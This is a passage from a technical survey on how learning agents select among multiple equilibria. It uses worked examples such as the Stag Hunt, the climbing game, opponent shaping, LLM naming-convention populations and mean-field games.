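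The approach works when interactions are nearly symmetric. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (Plank and Zhang, 2026) studies players who each steer their own state, observe only that state, and are penalised for its distance from the others' states. If player i weights its distance from player j exactly as j weights its distance from i, the game has an exact potential, and independent policy gradient shrinks the error by a constant factor per step. If the weights differ, a projected version converges equally fast to an approximate equilibrium, with an error proportional to the asymmetry. By contrast, in the linear-quadratic games where policy gradient almost surely avoids the equilibrium, all players steer one shared state. Plank and Zhang also assume that the potential, which is minimised here, is convex, which rules out separate local optima.

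### Two ways to miss the best outcome

"Global convergence" in these theorems means convergence to some equilibrium from every starting point. That equilibrium may not be the best one, for two reasons.

The highest point of the potential need not be the best outcome for the players. In the Stag Hunt, Φ = 4p1p2 − 3p1 − 3p2 is 0 when both hunt hare and −2 when both hunt stag. An algorithm that found the global maximum of Φ would have both hunt hare, which gives each hunter 3 instead of the 4 they would get from hunting stag together.

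Learners can also stop at a lower peak, even when the highest is best for all of them. Claus and Boutilier's 1998 climbing game is a standard example. Two players each choose A, B or C, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Player 1: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose each player first assumes that its partner chooses at random. Player 1 expects −6.3 from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C. Player 2 expects −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both choose C and receive 5. Player 1 then sees that B would give 6 against C, and switches. Player 2 sees that B would now give 7, and switches too. At (B, B) neither player can gain by switching alone, and a switch to A would lower the payoff by 37.

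Learning with exact gradients and small steps also ends at (B, B) if both players start by choosing each action with equal probability. To reach (A, A) from (B, B), both must change at once. If the partner only ever chooses A or B, A is a player's best choice only when the player expects the partner to choose A with probability above 30/41, or about 73%. Otherwise C is at least as good as A, since its payoff is never below 0.

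### The price of anarchy

A bound on the worst equilibrium would limit how much these learners can lose. The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the best outcome a central planner could arrange. For costs, it is a ratio of at least 1. For payoffs, *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhang and Doan, 2022) divides the players' total value by the highest possible total, so the ratio is at most 1 when the values are positive.

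Their theorem for Markov games uses a condition called smoothness. Let V(π) be the players' total value under the joint policy π. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of joint policies π and π̄,

Σ_i V_i(π̄_i; π_−i) ≥ λV(π̄) − μV(π).

On the left, each player in turn switches alone to its part of π̄. If π is a Nash policy, none of these switches pays, so V(π) is at least the left side. Setting π̄ to the best joint policy π* gives V(π) ≥ λV(π*) − μV(π), and therefore

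V(π) ≥ λ/(1 + μ) · V(π*).

The bound holds whichever equilibrium the players reach. In the Stag Hunt, λ = 1 and μ = 4/3 satisfy the condition, so every equilibrium earns at least 3/7, or 43%, of the best total. The worst equilibrium earns 75%. The climbing game fails the condition, so the theorem gives no bound there. At (A, B) the total is −60, so with π̄ = (A, A) the right side is 22λ + 60μ, while the left side is 11 − 30 = −19. Smoothness limits how much one player's choice can harm the others, and in the climbing game that harm is severe.

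### When the worst equilibrium repels learners

The climbing game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses A with probability 5/16 and C otherwise. Its expected payoff is 3.4, or 31% of the optimum, compared with 64% at (B, B). Learners almost never end at the mixed equilibrium, because a small joint shift towards A or towards C raises both players' payoffs.

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, argue that such points distort the whole theory. They prove that in a potential game, apart from degenerate cases, every equilibrium in which some player randomises is a saddle of the potential. More surprisingly, the pure equilibria in the textbook examples that show that the price-of-anarchy bound is tight are also unstable.

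One of these examples has three drivers and six roads, h1 to h3 and g1 to g3, where the cost of a road equals its number of users. Driver i can take the short route h_i, g_i or the long route g_(i+1), h_(i−1), h_(i+1), counting in a circle. If everyone takes the short route, each driver has a cost of 2. If everyone takes the long route, each has a cost of 5, and a driver who switches alone still has a cost of 5, so the long routes are an equilibrium. Their total cost is 15, compared with 6 for the short routes. The ratio is 5/2, the highest possible for costs that are linear in the number of users.

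But if every driver takes the short route with probability q, that route costs 5 − 3q on average and the long one costs 5 + q. The short route is cheaper for any q above zero, so learning moves away from the equilibrium that defines the bound. Piliouras and colleagues show that this equilibrium is a maximum of a potential that learning reduces.

They also criticise the ratio itself. Adding a constant to every payoff changes the ratio but not the incentives or the learning path. With 30 added to each payoff in the climbing game, (B, B) earns 37 out of 41, or 90% of the optimum instead of 64%. The bound of 5/2 assumes costs of the form ax + b for x users, with a and b nonnegative. If b may be negative while all costs stay positive, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even with two players and two strategies each. Such costs can easily arise, for example 2x − 1 on a machine where the first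 job takes one second and each later job takes two because of a set-up period.

Their last result concerns learners who do not reach an equilibrium. In congestion games with very many small players and costs that are polynomials of degree p, the classical ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost grows only like p/ln p. But when players take steps that do not shrink as congestion grows, learning can cycle or become chaotic, with an average cost in symmetric networks of 2^p times the optimum (16 times for p = 4).

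The critique is convincing for the tight examples, where the worst equilibria are unstable, but poor equilibria can also be stable. In the climbing game, (B, B) is a strict equilibrium that attracts all nearby play, as is (hare, hare) in the Stag Hunt.

### Teams that share one policy

Designers of cooperative systems often train one policy and give every agent a copy. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) study this case in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. They assume that all agents share one payoff, which stays the same if agents swap places. They prove that if no small change to the shared policy raises the payoff, then no agent can raise it by changing only its own policy, however large the change.

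To prove this, suppose one agent could gain g by switching to action a. Let all n agents instead shift a small probability δ to a. The chance that exactly one agent's action changes is about nδ, and the chance that two or more change is of order δ². The joint shift therefore raises the payoff by about nδg when δ is small, so the shared policy was not a local optimum.

The theorem also has an approximate version for payoffs that differ slightly between agents, and it extends to several competing teams. It does not directly cover policies such as normal distributions over continuous actions, because the proof relies on agents being able to shift a little probability onto a single action.

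Retraining one copy of a shared policy while the rest stay fixed therefore cannot improve a team at a local optimum. At least two copies must change together, and whether a small joint change helps depends on whether the policy randomises. Suppose two taxis each choose between a group of passengers going home and a group going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis choose different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. With one shared policy, the best they can do is choose each group with probability 1/2, for an average payoff of 1.5. If one taxi raises its probability of choosing work by δ and the other lowers it by δ, the average payoff becomes 1.5 + 2δ².

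Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside degenerate games, a local optimum among shared policies is stable under small joint changes exactly when it is deterministic. Independent gradient learners who leave an unstable optimum can do better than the shared policy. But owners who modify their taxis without coordinating may do worse. For instance, if both choose "always work", the payoff falls to 1.

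To estimate how common instability is, they generated 100 games for each combination of 2 to 5 players and 2 to 5 actions, and searched each game for the best shared policy. When payoffs were uniformly random, that policy was mixed, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of games, depending on size. It was never mixed in games whose highest payoffs always came from everyone choosing the same action. The searches used 20 attempts per game, so some of the policies may not be the true optimum.

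Stability does not guarantee a good shared policy either. Suppose two copies of one program play the climbing game without knowing which of them is player 1. Averaged over the two roles, the payoff for B against C is 3. Gradient learning on the shared policy, starting from equal probabilities, now ends with both copies choosing C for a payoff of 5. This policy is a deterministic strict Nash equilibrium and is stable against small joint changes, but its payoff is less than half that of (A, A).

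### The other "monotonicity"

Papers on cooperative reinforcement learning also use the word "monotonic", with a meaning unrelated to monotone games. In QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, each agent estimates a value for each of its actions. A mixing network combines the agents' values into one value for the team, and its non-negative weights ensure that the team's value never falls when an agent's own value rises. The team's value is therefore maximised when each agent picks the action with its own highest value. With ten agents and five actions each, this means comparing 50 values per decision instead of searching almost 10 million joint actions.

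A game can satisfy this condition without being monotone. If two agents each choose 1 or 2 and both receive the product of their choices, a higher choice is always better, so QMIX can represent the payoffs exactly. But the game is not monotone, for the same reason that the earlier game with common payoff x1x2 is not.

QMIX cannot represent the climbing game, because it requires each agent to rank its actions in the same order whatever its partner does. In this game, player 1 should prefer A to B if its partner plays A, but B to A if its partner plays B.

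Of all the tables that meet the condition, the one closest to the climbing game in squared error, with every cell weighted equally, gives (C, C) the highest value.

| Fitted value | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 4.25 | −17.7 | 4.25 |
| **Player 1: B** | −17.7 | −17.7 | 4.25 |
| **Player 1: C** | 4.25 | 0 | 5 |

Agents that act on this table choose C and receive 5. The fit is poor at (A, A) and (B, B) because the two payoffs of −30 dominate the error.

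Weighted QMIX (2020) keeps the monotonic mixing but changes the weights in the fit. Its optimistic version gives overestimates less weight than underestimates. Overestimating the two −30 cells then adds little to the loss, and if the reduced weight is small enough, the best-fitting table ranks (A, A) first, at about 11. However, the fitted values of bad joint actions are far too high.

Other methods drop monotonic mixing, because decentralised choice only requires that the agents' individually best actions together form the best joint action. QTRAN, from 2019, learns an unrestricted joint value alongside the individual ones and uses training penalties to enforce this condition. QPLEX, from 2020, builds the condition into the network's structure and can represent any joint value that satisfies it. In the climbing game, both could represent the true payoffs and still have each agent rank A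 first.

Agents may not find the best outcome even if they can represent it. If both currently choose C and each picks an action uniformly at random 10% of the time, they play (A, A) about once in 900 rounds.

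## What decides which equilibrium is reached

When learning can converge to several equilibria, as in the Stag Hunt and the climbing game, convergence theorems don't establish which one the learners will reach. That depends on where they start, how they update their strategies and how much they explore, all of which designers can influence.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Game theorists rank equilibria by two criteria from Harsanyi and Selten (1988). An equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player earns more in it. Risk dominance depends on what a player loses by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium. In a game with two players, two actions each and two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two players' losses is larger.

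In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who switches from stag to hare while the other keeps hunting stag gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. A hunter who switches from hare to stag while the other keeps hunting hare gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. The product of the two hunters' losses is 1 at the stag equilibrium and 9 at the hare equilibrium, so hare is risk-dominant although stag is payoff-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is also the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either action.

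In a game for two language-model agents in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), each agent either makes a query or works locally. Each gets a payoff of 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if neither does, but an agent does better by querying only if it believes the probability that its partner will query is above 0.90.

In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium also has the larger basin of attraction under gradient learning, because the boundary between the basins passes through the mixed equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, hare attracts 87.5% of starting points.

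Random mistakes can decide where a population ends up in the long run. In the model in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026), one randomly chosen agent at a time revises its action, usually picking the best reply to the current population but occasionally making a mistake. Mistakes keep the population moving forever, but as they become rarer it spends almost all its time at one equilibrium, which is called stochastically stable. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) credits Kandori and colleagues (1993) with finding that small, persistent shocks select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

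In the long run, the population is nearly always at hare because leaving stag takes fewer simultaneous mistakes than leaving hare. In a population of 100 hunters who all hunt stag, 26 must err at the same time before hare becomes the better choice. If all hunt hare, 76 must err at the same time before stag becomes the better choice, which is far less likely. But the move from stag to hare can take a very long time. If each hunter errs 5% of the time, the chance that at least 26 of the 100 err at a given moment is about 3 in a trillion. Until enough hunters err at once, the population stays at the equilibrium it started near.

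Mohammadi and colleagues show that the agents' attitude to risk can change which equilibrium they choose in the long run. Their agents value an uncertain payoff R at (1/β)·log E[e^(βR)], which equals the expected payoff when β is close to zero and gives more weight to good outcomes when β is positive. An agent with β = 1 values an even chance of 4 or 0 at 3.3 instead of 2, and so prefers it to a certain 3. In the Stag Hunt, agents choose stag in the long run once β exceeds about 0.61. Risk-averse agents, with negative β, still choose hare, which has the better worst-case payoff.

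### Shaping a partner's next update

The update rule can change which equilibrium is reached even when the game and the starting point stay the same. Plain gradient learning reaches the stag equilibrium from 12.5% of starting points, and replicator dynamics reaches it from 16.1%. If each hunter instead adjusts a parameter θ and plays stag with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the share is about 20%.

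All three rules treat the partner's strategy as fixed during each update. In opponent shaping, an agent takes into account that its partner is also learning and that its own strategy affects what the partner learns. The idea comes from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) by Foerster and colleagues, whose method is known as LOLA. Player 1 assumes that player 2 will take one ordinary gradient step of size η, and it maximises its payoff after that step:

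u1(x1, x2 + η·∂u2/∂x2).

The assumed step depends on x1, so player 1 differentiates through it. When each strategy is a single number, player 1 follows

∂u1/∂x1 + η · (∂²u2/∂x1∂x2) · (∂u1/∂x2).

The extra term in LOLA's update is the product of how much a change in x1 alters player 2's next step and how much player 1 gains from a change in x2. The full derivative contains one more term, which LOLA drops.

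In the Stag Hunt, the first factor is 4 and the second is 4p1, so the extra term is 16ηp1. This term always pushes the first hunter towards stag, because hunting stag more often shifts the partner's next step towards stag, which benefits the first hunter. With η = 0.05, two hunters who both use this rule end at stag whenever p1 + p2 starts above 1.25, instead of 1.5, so the basin of stag grows from 12.5% to 28.1% of the square.

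LOLA's best-known result is in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, a player scores higher by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does, but both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat, cooperating with high probability after the partner cooperates and defecting after it defects.

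Shaping can also make everyone worse off. In the two-firm market, each firm would like the other to produce less, and can cause this by producing more itself. The extra term is ηx1. With η = 0.2, both firms settle at 4.29 units instead of 4 and earn 14.7 each instead of 16. This outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium, because either firm would gain if it alone cut its output.

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) contains a game in which LOLA can converge only to outcomes that are worse for both agents, whatever the assumed step size. The paper's own variant keeps the term that LOLA drops. LOLA can also drive learners away from points where plain gradient learning would settle, as in the two-firm market. Earlier researchers suspected that this happens because each agent assumes its partner is a naive learner, which is false when the partner is shaping too. But *COLA* (2022)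 proves that learners whose assumptions about each other are consistent can also leave such points.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists three practical obstacles to using LOLA: the agent must know its partner's learning rule, the second derivatives are noisy to estimate, and the method accounts for only the partner's next update. Later methods avoid some of these obstacles. Advantage Alignment, described in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), needs no second derivatives. An agent gives extra weight to actions that benefit its partner when it has recently done better than expected, and to actions that hurt its partner when it has done worse. This resembles tit-for-tat, but the formula works with any number of agents and with continuous actions.

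### Entering a chosen basin

Shcherbinin and colleagues ask whether shaping makes learners more likely to reach a preferred equilibrium. They use an outside criterion, such as the highest total payoff, to select some of the stable equilibria as targets. The local theorem guarantees convergence within a ball around each target. The basin-entry probability is the probability that the policies lie in one of these balls after a fixed number of updates. The criterion determines which runs count as successes but does not affect the updates.

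They study Meta-MAPG, a method that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2021 for fast adaptation. Each agent differentiates through a chain of several future updates, its own as well as its partners'. The joint update becomes

v(x) + λ(M_own(x) + M_peer(x)),

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The own-learning term M_own reflects how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates. It vanishes at an equilibrium where the agent's gradient is zero. The peer-learning term M_peer reflects how the policy affects the partners' later updates, and in general it does not vanish there, just as the term ηx1 did not vanish at the market's equilibrium.

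Their main theorem assumes that the correction itself pulls learners together near the target. This local alignment condition requires the symmetric part of the correction's matrix of derivatives at the target to have only negative eigenvalues, the largest of which is −μ_M. If the original pull has strength μ, the correction raises it to about μ + λμ_M, and the certified ball grows in the same proportion for small λ. The point learning converges to also shifts by an amount proportional to λ. A larger ball raises the chance of entry only if learners are more likely to start in it than in the old one, which the authors assume separately.

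The alignment condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the Stag Hunt, the extra term 16ηp1 points towards stag everywhere and more than doubles the basin, but it grows with p1, so its derivative is positive and the condition fails. Shcherbinin and colleagues check the direction of the peer correction on a grid of Stag Hunt starting points and find that it points mostly towards mutual cooperation, with an average cosine of 0.83. This is good evidence that the correction helps in this game, but they do not measure μ_M, so it does not establish the theorem's condition. Always hunting stag also requires an infinite θ in their policy parameterization, so a theorem about a finite equilibrium does not strictly cover the experiment.

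On the grid of 441 starting points, the share that ended in cooperation rose from 27.0% under plain policy gradient to 42.6% under Meta-MAPG. These figures are not comparable with the 12.5% and 28.1% in the worked example here, because the setup differs. Each version was run from 100 random starts to find out which term was responsible for the increase.

| Update | Stag Hunt: runs ending in cooperation | Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma: runs ending in cooperation |
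|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning term only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning term only | 42% | 32% |
| With both terms | 42% | 37% |

The peer-learning term accounts for nearly all of the gain. In the Stag Hunt, the 95% intervals for 27% and 42% overlap slightly, but the grid is stronger evidence because 72 starting points switched to cooperation and none switched away. Larger steps alone did not produce the effect. Plain policy gradient, with its steps scaled up to match Meta-MAPG's, reached cooperation from 27.2% of starts, compared with 43.3% for Meta-MAPG. Raising λ from 0 to 5 increased the share of starts that reached cooperation from 29.8% to 62.8%.

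Because the correction shifts the point where learning settles, the authors propose removing it once the learners have entered the right basin, a schedule they call shape-then-cool. They prove that learning then converges to the original equilibrium, provided that the policies are inside the certified ball when the correction starts to fade and stay there afterwards. In 80 Stag Hunt runs of 2,000 steps, 42.5% reached cooperation with this schedule, 41.25% with a permanent correction and 31.25% with none. Removing the correction rather than keeping it made no measurable difference in these runs.

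The gains did not carry over to neural networks. In Overcooked, where two cooks separated by a counter must make soup together, the median final return over 25 runs was zero for every method. The version with only the peer-learning term had the highest mean, 4.77, against 3.10 for ordinary independent learning, but almost all of that 4.77 came from a single run with a return of 117. None of the 25 shape-then-cool runs learned the task. The methods did not clearly differ on three simpler cooperative tasks, and all of them ended in mutual defection in a neural version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

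### Uniqueness through exploration

Exploration also affects which equilibrium is reached, because enough of it leaves only one. In softmax choice, an agent plays each action with probability proportional to e^(payoff/T), where payoff is the action's expected payoff against the others' current play. A higher temperature T means more exploration. As T falls to zero, the agent's play approaches its best reply, and as T grows, it approaches playing every action equally often. A softmax equilibrium, which economists call a quantal response equilibrium, is a profile in which every agent plays its softmax choice against the others.

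Hussain and colleagues prove that Q-learning with softmax choice, in its continuous-time form, converges to a single such equilibrium in any finite game if

T > δ(N − 1).

Here N is the number of players and δ is the most that one player can change the payoff of any other player's action. The proof uses the fact that a softmax equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a modified game, in which each player receives a bonus for randomising, equal to T times the entropy of its strategy. A large enough bonus outweighs the interactions between players and makes the modified game strictly monotone, up to weights like Rosen's.

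In the Stag Hunt, δ is 4 because a partner can change the payoff of stag from 4 to 0, so the theorem requires T above 4. Much less is enough. A softmax equilibrium must satisfy

p = 1/(1 + e^((3 − 4p)/T)).

At T = 2, the right side rises by at most half as much as p does, so the two sides are equal at only one point. At that point, each hunter chooses stag with probability 0.28 and earns 2.47 on average. This is less than the 4 and 3 each hunter earns in the two pure equilibria, because the hunters often fail to coordinate.

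| Temperature T | Probability of stag in equilibrium | Payoff to each hunter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.99, 0.83 or almost 0 | 3.96, 3.26 or 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 2.84 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 2.47 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 2.44 |

The equilibrium near stag disappears when T rises above about 0.28, leaving only the one near hare. Lowering the temperature from above this value does not bring the hunters back to stag. If they lower it slowly, they follow the remaining equilibrium to hare. Exploration makes the outcome predictable here by removing the better equilibrium.

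The loss also occurs in games other than the Stag Hunt. Hussain and colleagues simulated 35 randomly generated games with five and with seven players. The players' total payoff, averaged over time, generally fell as the temperature rose, though not in every game. In two three-player games where learning cycles at low temperatures, the players earned more while cycling than after exploration made them converge.

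### Aiming at the best equilibrium without a coordinator

Some decentralised methods search for the best equilibrium directly. Kiremitci and colleagues cite two earlier examples. Marden and colleagues (2014) designed rules for players who see only their own payoffs, under which the stochastically stable outcomes are those that no other outcome improves for everyone. Pradelski and Young (2012) did the same for equilibria. Both guarantees hold only in the long run and only for a repeated game whose state does not change. Logit learning, a noisy version of best reply, reaches the maximum of the potential in potential games, but in the Stag Hunt the potential is highest when both players hunt hare.

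In the single-bit scheme of Kiremitci and colleagues, the reports of contentment steer agents who try out random joint strategies towards the best equilibrium. An agent that could gain noticeably by deviating never reports contentment. Otherwise it does so with probability

ξ^(C − payoff),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that all agents share and C is at least as large as any payoff. When all agents are content at once, their probabilities multiply and the exponents add, so the chance of unanimous contentment rises exponentially with the total payoff. No agent needs to know the others' payoffs. Each agent counts how often each of its own strategies was part of a unanimous round, and eventually commits to the one with the highest count.

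In the Stag Hunt with ξ = 0.1 and C = 4, both hunters are always content at stag. At hare, each is content with probability 0.1, so both are content 1% of the time. They are never both content when they choose differently, because at least one would gain by switching. Stag therefore has about 100 times as many unanimously content rounds as hare, wherever the hunters began.

The guarantee is that the expected total shortfall from the best equilibrium grows only logarithmically with time, apart from a steady loss proportional to the exploration within each trial. It depends on several assumptions:

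- One pure approximate equilibrium is strictly better than all others. With two equally good ones, agents who commit separately could each pick their part of a different one.
- Every joint strategy is clearly inside or clearly outside the set of approximate equilibria.
- Each trial lasts long enough for every agent to estimate its own payoff and its best alternative accurately.
- ξ is small enough to separate the best equilibrium from the next best, and all agents use the same value.

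As the authors note, an agent with a smaller ξ gives its own payoff more weight in the choice. A selfish agent therefore has a reason to cheat, and the scheme cannot detect it. The scheme is also slow. In a test with three agents, three states and three actions, there were 19,683 joint strategies, and the agents explored for a million trials of 200 or 250 steps each, which is at least 200 million steps in total. Other things equal, the number of trials that the theorem prescribes grows with the square of the number of joint strategies.

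### Language-model agents that settle on a convention

Populations of language models also select equilibria, though their designers may not intend it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 copies of a model played a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw only its last five interactions, and the prompt did not mention a population.

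All ten letters give the same payoff, so neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance favours any of them. Populations of each of the four models still agreed on a single letter, within 15 rounds for three of the models. But they settled on some letters more often than others, even for models whose agents showed no preference on their first move.

Such a preference developed among Llama 3.1 agents choosing between two letters, Q and M. On the first move, they chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. After two failed matches, an agent that had played M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, M's share had reached 56%, and successful matches then reinforced it.

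The study also tested how hard a convention is to overturn by adding committed agents who always used the other letter. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Letters that won more often were harder to dislodge, which the paper interprets as a larger and deeper basin of attraction. In Llama 3.1, populations abandoned the weaker letter even without committed agents, so it was not a stable convention. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the figures for current models may be quite different.

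Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Flint Ashery and colleagues defend their study in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), arguing that the models, when asked, answered that they were playing a single partner, and that agents following a memorised script would not have given in to a committed minority. The objection somewhat weakens the claim that agreement arose spontaneously. It matters less for equilibrium selection, because an agent could know that coordination games end in agreement without knowing which letter will win.

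Group size also affects which equilibrium is reached. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extracted each model's choice probabilities for every possible memory and used them to simulate large populations with little computation. They tested four models and eleven pairs of words. In small groups, chance early on could lead the group to agree on either word. As groups grew, one word won more and more often, until every population that reached agreement chose it. The size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

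In a large population, chance differences between individuals average out, so a group that starts with empty memories follows almost the same path every time. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that the losing word is sometimes also a stable equilibrium. In those cases, the population would keep that word if it already used it, but never adopts it when starting with empty memories.

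## Mean-field games with several equilibria

In a very large population, one agent's choice has almost no effect on the others. Mean-field games take the limit of infinitely many identical agents, each of whom responds only to the population distribution. Lasry and Lions, and independently Huang, Malhamé and Caines, introduced the theory around 2006. It replaces a game among many players with a control problem for one representative agent and a condition that the population distribution matches the one produced by that agent's optimal behavior. Several equilibria can still exist, although many convergence theorems assume only one.

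### Equilibrium as a fixed point

Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, describe the version with finitely many states, actions and time steps. Let ν_t(s, a) be the share of the population that is in state s and takes action a at time t. An agent who does this receives the reward r_t(s, a, ν_t) and moves to state s′ with probability P_t(s′|s, a, ν_t). The list ν = (ν_0, …, ν_T) is the population flow. Two maps connect flows and policies:

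- BR(ν) is the set of policies that earn a single agent the most when the population follows ν.
- M(π) is the flow that results when everyone uses the policy π.

A mean-field equilibrium is a pair (π, ν) with π ∈ BR(ν) and ν = M(π), so the policy π is a best reply to the population flow ν that it generates. To compute the exploitability of π, one holds the population at M(π).

At least one equilibrium exists whenever rewards and transition probabilities change continuously with ν. If transitions do not depend on the population and N players all use an equilibrium policy π, then for large enough N no player can gain more than ε by switching to another policy that depends only on time and its own state.

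A one-shot choice between two equally good roads is a useful test case. Let p be the share of drivers on road 1, and let each road's reward be minus its share of the traffic, so road 1's reward exceeds road 2's by 1 − 2p. The only equilibrium is p = 1/2.

### When the response map contracts

The definition suggests an algorithm that starts with some flow, computes a best response, computes the flow that this policy generates, and repeats. If each round shrinks the distance between any two flows by at least a constant factor, the map from flow to flow is a contraction. It then has exactly one fixed point, and the iteration converges to it from every start, with the error shrinking by at least the same factor each round.

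Guo and Laurière give a sufficient condition. Every flow must have a single best response, which changes by at most L_BR times the change in the flow, and

L_BR · [1 + K + K² + … + K^T] < 1, where K = L_P + |S||A|.

L_P bounds how fast the transition probabilities change with the population, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With ten states, five actions, T = 10 and L_P = 0, the bracket is about 10^17, so the best response must hardly depend on the population.

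In finite games, a best response jumps from one action to another when their values cross, however small the change in the population that caused it, so better constants would not generally make the contraction condition hold. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 theorem of Cui and Koeppl that, in finite-horizon games, the map from flow to flow either is constant or has no bound on its rate of change, whichever rule breaks ties between best responses. The contraction theorem therefore covers little more than games in which one policy is best whatever the others do.

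In the two-road example, if 60% of drivers start on road 1, everyone's best response is road 2. Road 1 is then empty, so everyone's best response is road 1, and the fraction p of drivers on road 1 alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Moving only a fraction α of the way to the best response in each round keeps p within about α/2 of the equilibrium, but p still does not settle.

### When crowding lowers rewards

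The other standard condition is Lasry–Lions monotonicity. It requires that transitions do not depend on the population and that, at every time t,

Σ_{s,a} [r_t(s, a, ν) − r_t(s, a, ν′)] · [ν(s, a) − ν′(s, a)] < 0

for any two distinct distributions ν and ν′. Agents must on balance earn less at the places and actions that become more popular. This is strict monotonicity with rewards in the role of the payoff gradient field. An agent's total reward is the sum of the rewards of all states and actions, each weighted by the probability that the agent is there, so the rewards are the agent's gradient in those probabilities. The uniqueness argument from the first section then applies, and any two equilibria have the same flow. Their policies may still differ, for instance in states that nobody visits.

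Congestion is the typical case. If the reward is a fixed amount minus λν(s, a), the sum equals −λ‖ν − ν′‖², which is −2(p − p′)² for the two roads.

Monotonicity does not guarantee that the plain iteration converges, since the two-road example is monotone and the iteration does not converge there. It does support convergence guarantees for two other algorithms. The first is fictitious play, in which agents best-respond to the average of all past flows. In the two-road example, everyone still picks the same road in any given round, but after k rounds the average share is within 1/(2k) of the equilibrium. The natural guarantee is therefore for the average flow and a policy reconstructed from it, not for the latest best response. In 2020, Perrin and colleagues proved that a continuous-time version converges under Lasry–Lions monotonicity.

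In online mirror descent, agents evaluate their current policy, add the resulting action values to a running total, and play each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its total. On the two roads, each round adds η(1 − 2p) to the log-odds of road 1, where η is the step size. The process converges from every start if η is below 4. Above 4, each step near the equilibrium overshoots by more than the last. If the crowding penalty is ten times as large, this threshold falls to 0.4. The threshold does not appear in continuous-time proofs, which assume infinitely small steps.

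Step size also had a large effect in Guo and Laurière's simulations. Agents prefer the lower wall of a room of 15 × 15 cells but lose reward in crowded cells. The loss grows with the logarithm of the local crowd, and transitions do not depend on the crowd, so the game is monotone. With a low congestion coefficient and no random movement, mirror descent with step size 0.1 had the lowest exploitability of eight tested configurations after 1,000 updates, about 0.008, while the plain iteration oscillated throughout. With a coefficient ten times higher, the same step size left the policy highly exploitable. Mirror descent with step size 0.01 reached an exploitability of 0.66, and a smoothed version of fictitious play reached 0.53.

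The uniqueness theorem's requirement on transitions also excludes some natural models, including two from Guo and Laurière. In their epidemic game, the chance of infection rises with the share of infected agents, and in their traffic model with states, congestion changes how long a driver must wait on a road.

### Animals that gather

Guo and Laurière's example of several equilibria is a group of animals that try to avoid predators. Each animal first moves to one of several places and then earns a reward if it stays there. If the population's distribution at that point is ν, staying at place i earns

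r^i · (1 − ‖ν − δ_i‖²/2),

where δ_i is the distribution in which every animal is at place i and stays, and r^i is the reward when all of them do. An animal is safest with the group.

Suppose there are two places and r^1 = r^2 = 1. If everyone is at place 1, staying there earns 1. The squared distance between δ_1 and δ_2 is 2, so staying at place 2 earns 1 − 2/2 = 0. If everyone is at place 2, the rewards are reversed. Going from δ_2 to δ_1 thus raises the reward at place 1 by 1 and its population by 1, and lowers both by 1 at place 2. The monotonicity sum is

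1 · 1 + (−1) · (−1) = +2,

where Lasry–Lions monotonicity requires a negative number. Gathering at place 1 is an equilibrium, because an animal that goes to place 2 alone gives up a reward of 1 for nothing. Gathering at place 2 is an equilibrium for the same reason.

If a share p goes to place 1, the same formula gives a payoff of 1 − (1 − p)² there and 1 − p² at place 2. The payoff at place 1 is therefore higher by 2p − 1, exactly the opposite of the road game, and the monotonicity sum is +2(p − p′)² for any two splits p and p′. A third equilibrium lies at p = 1/2, where both payoffs are 3/4. It resembles the mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, because a slight majority at either place makes that place the better choice.

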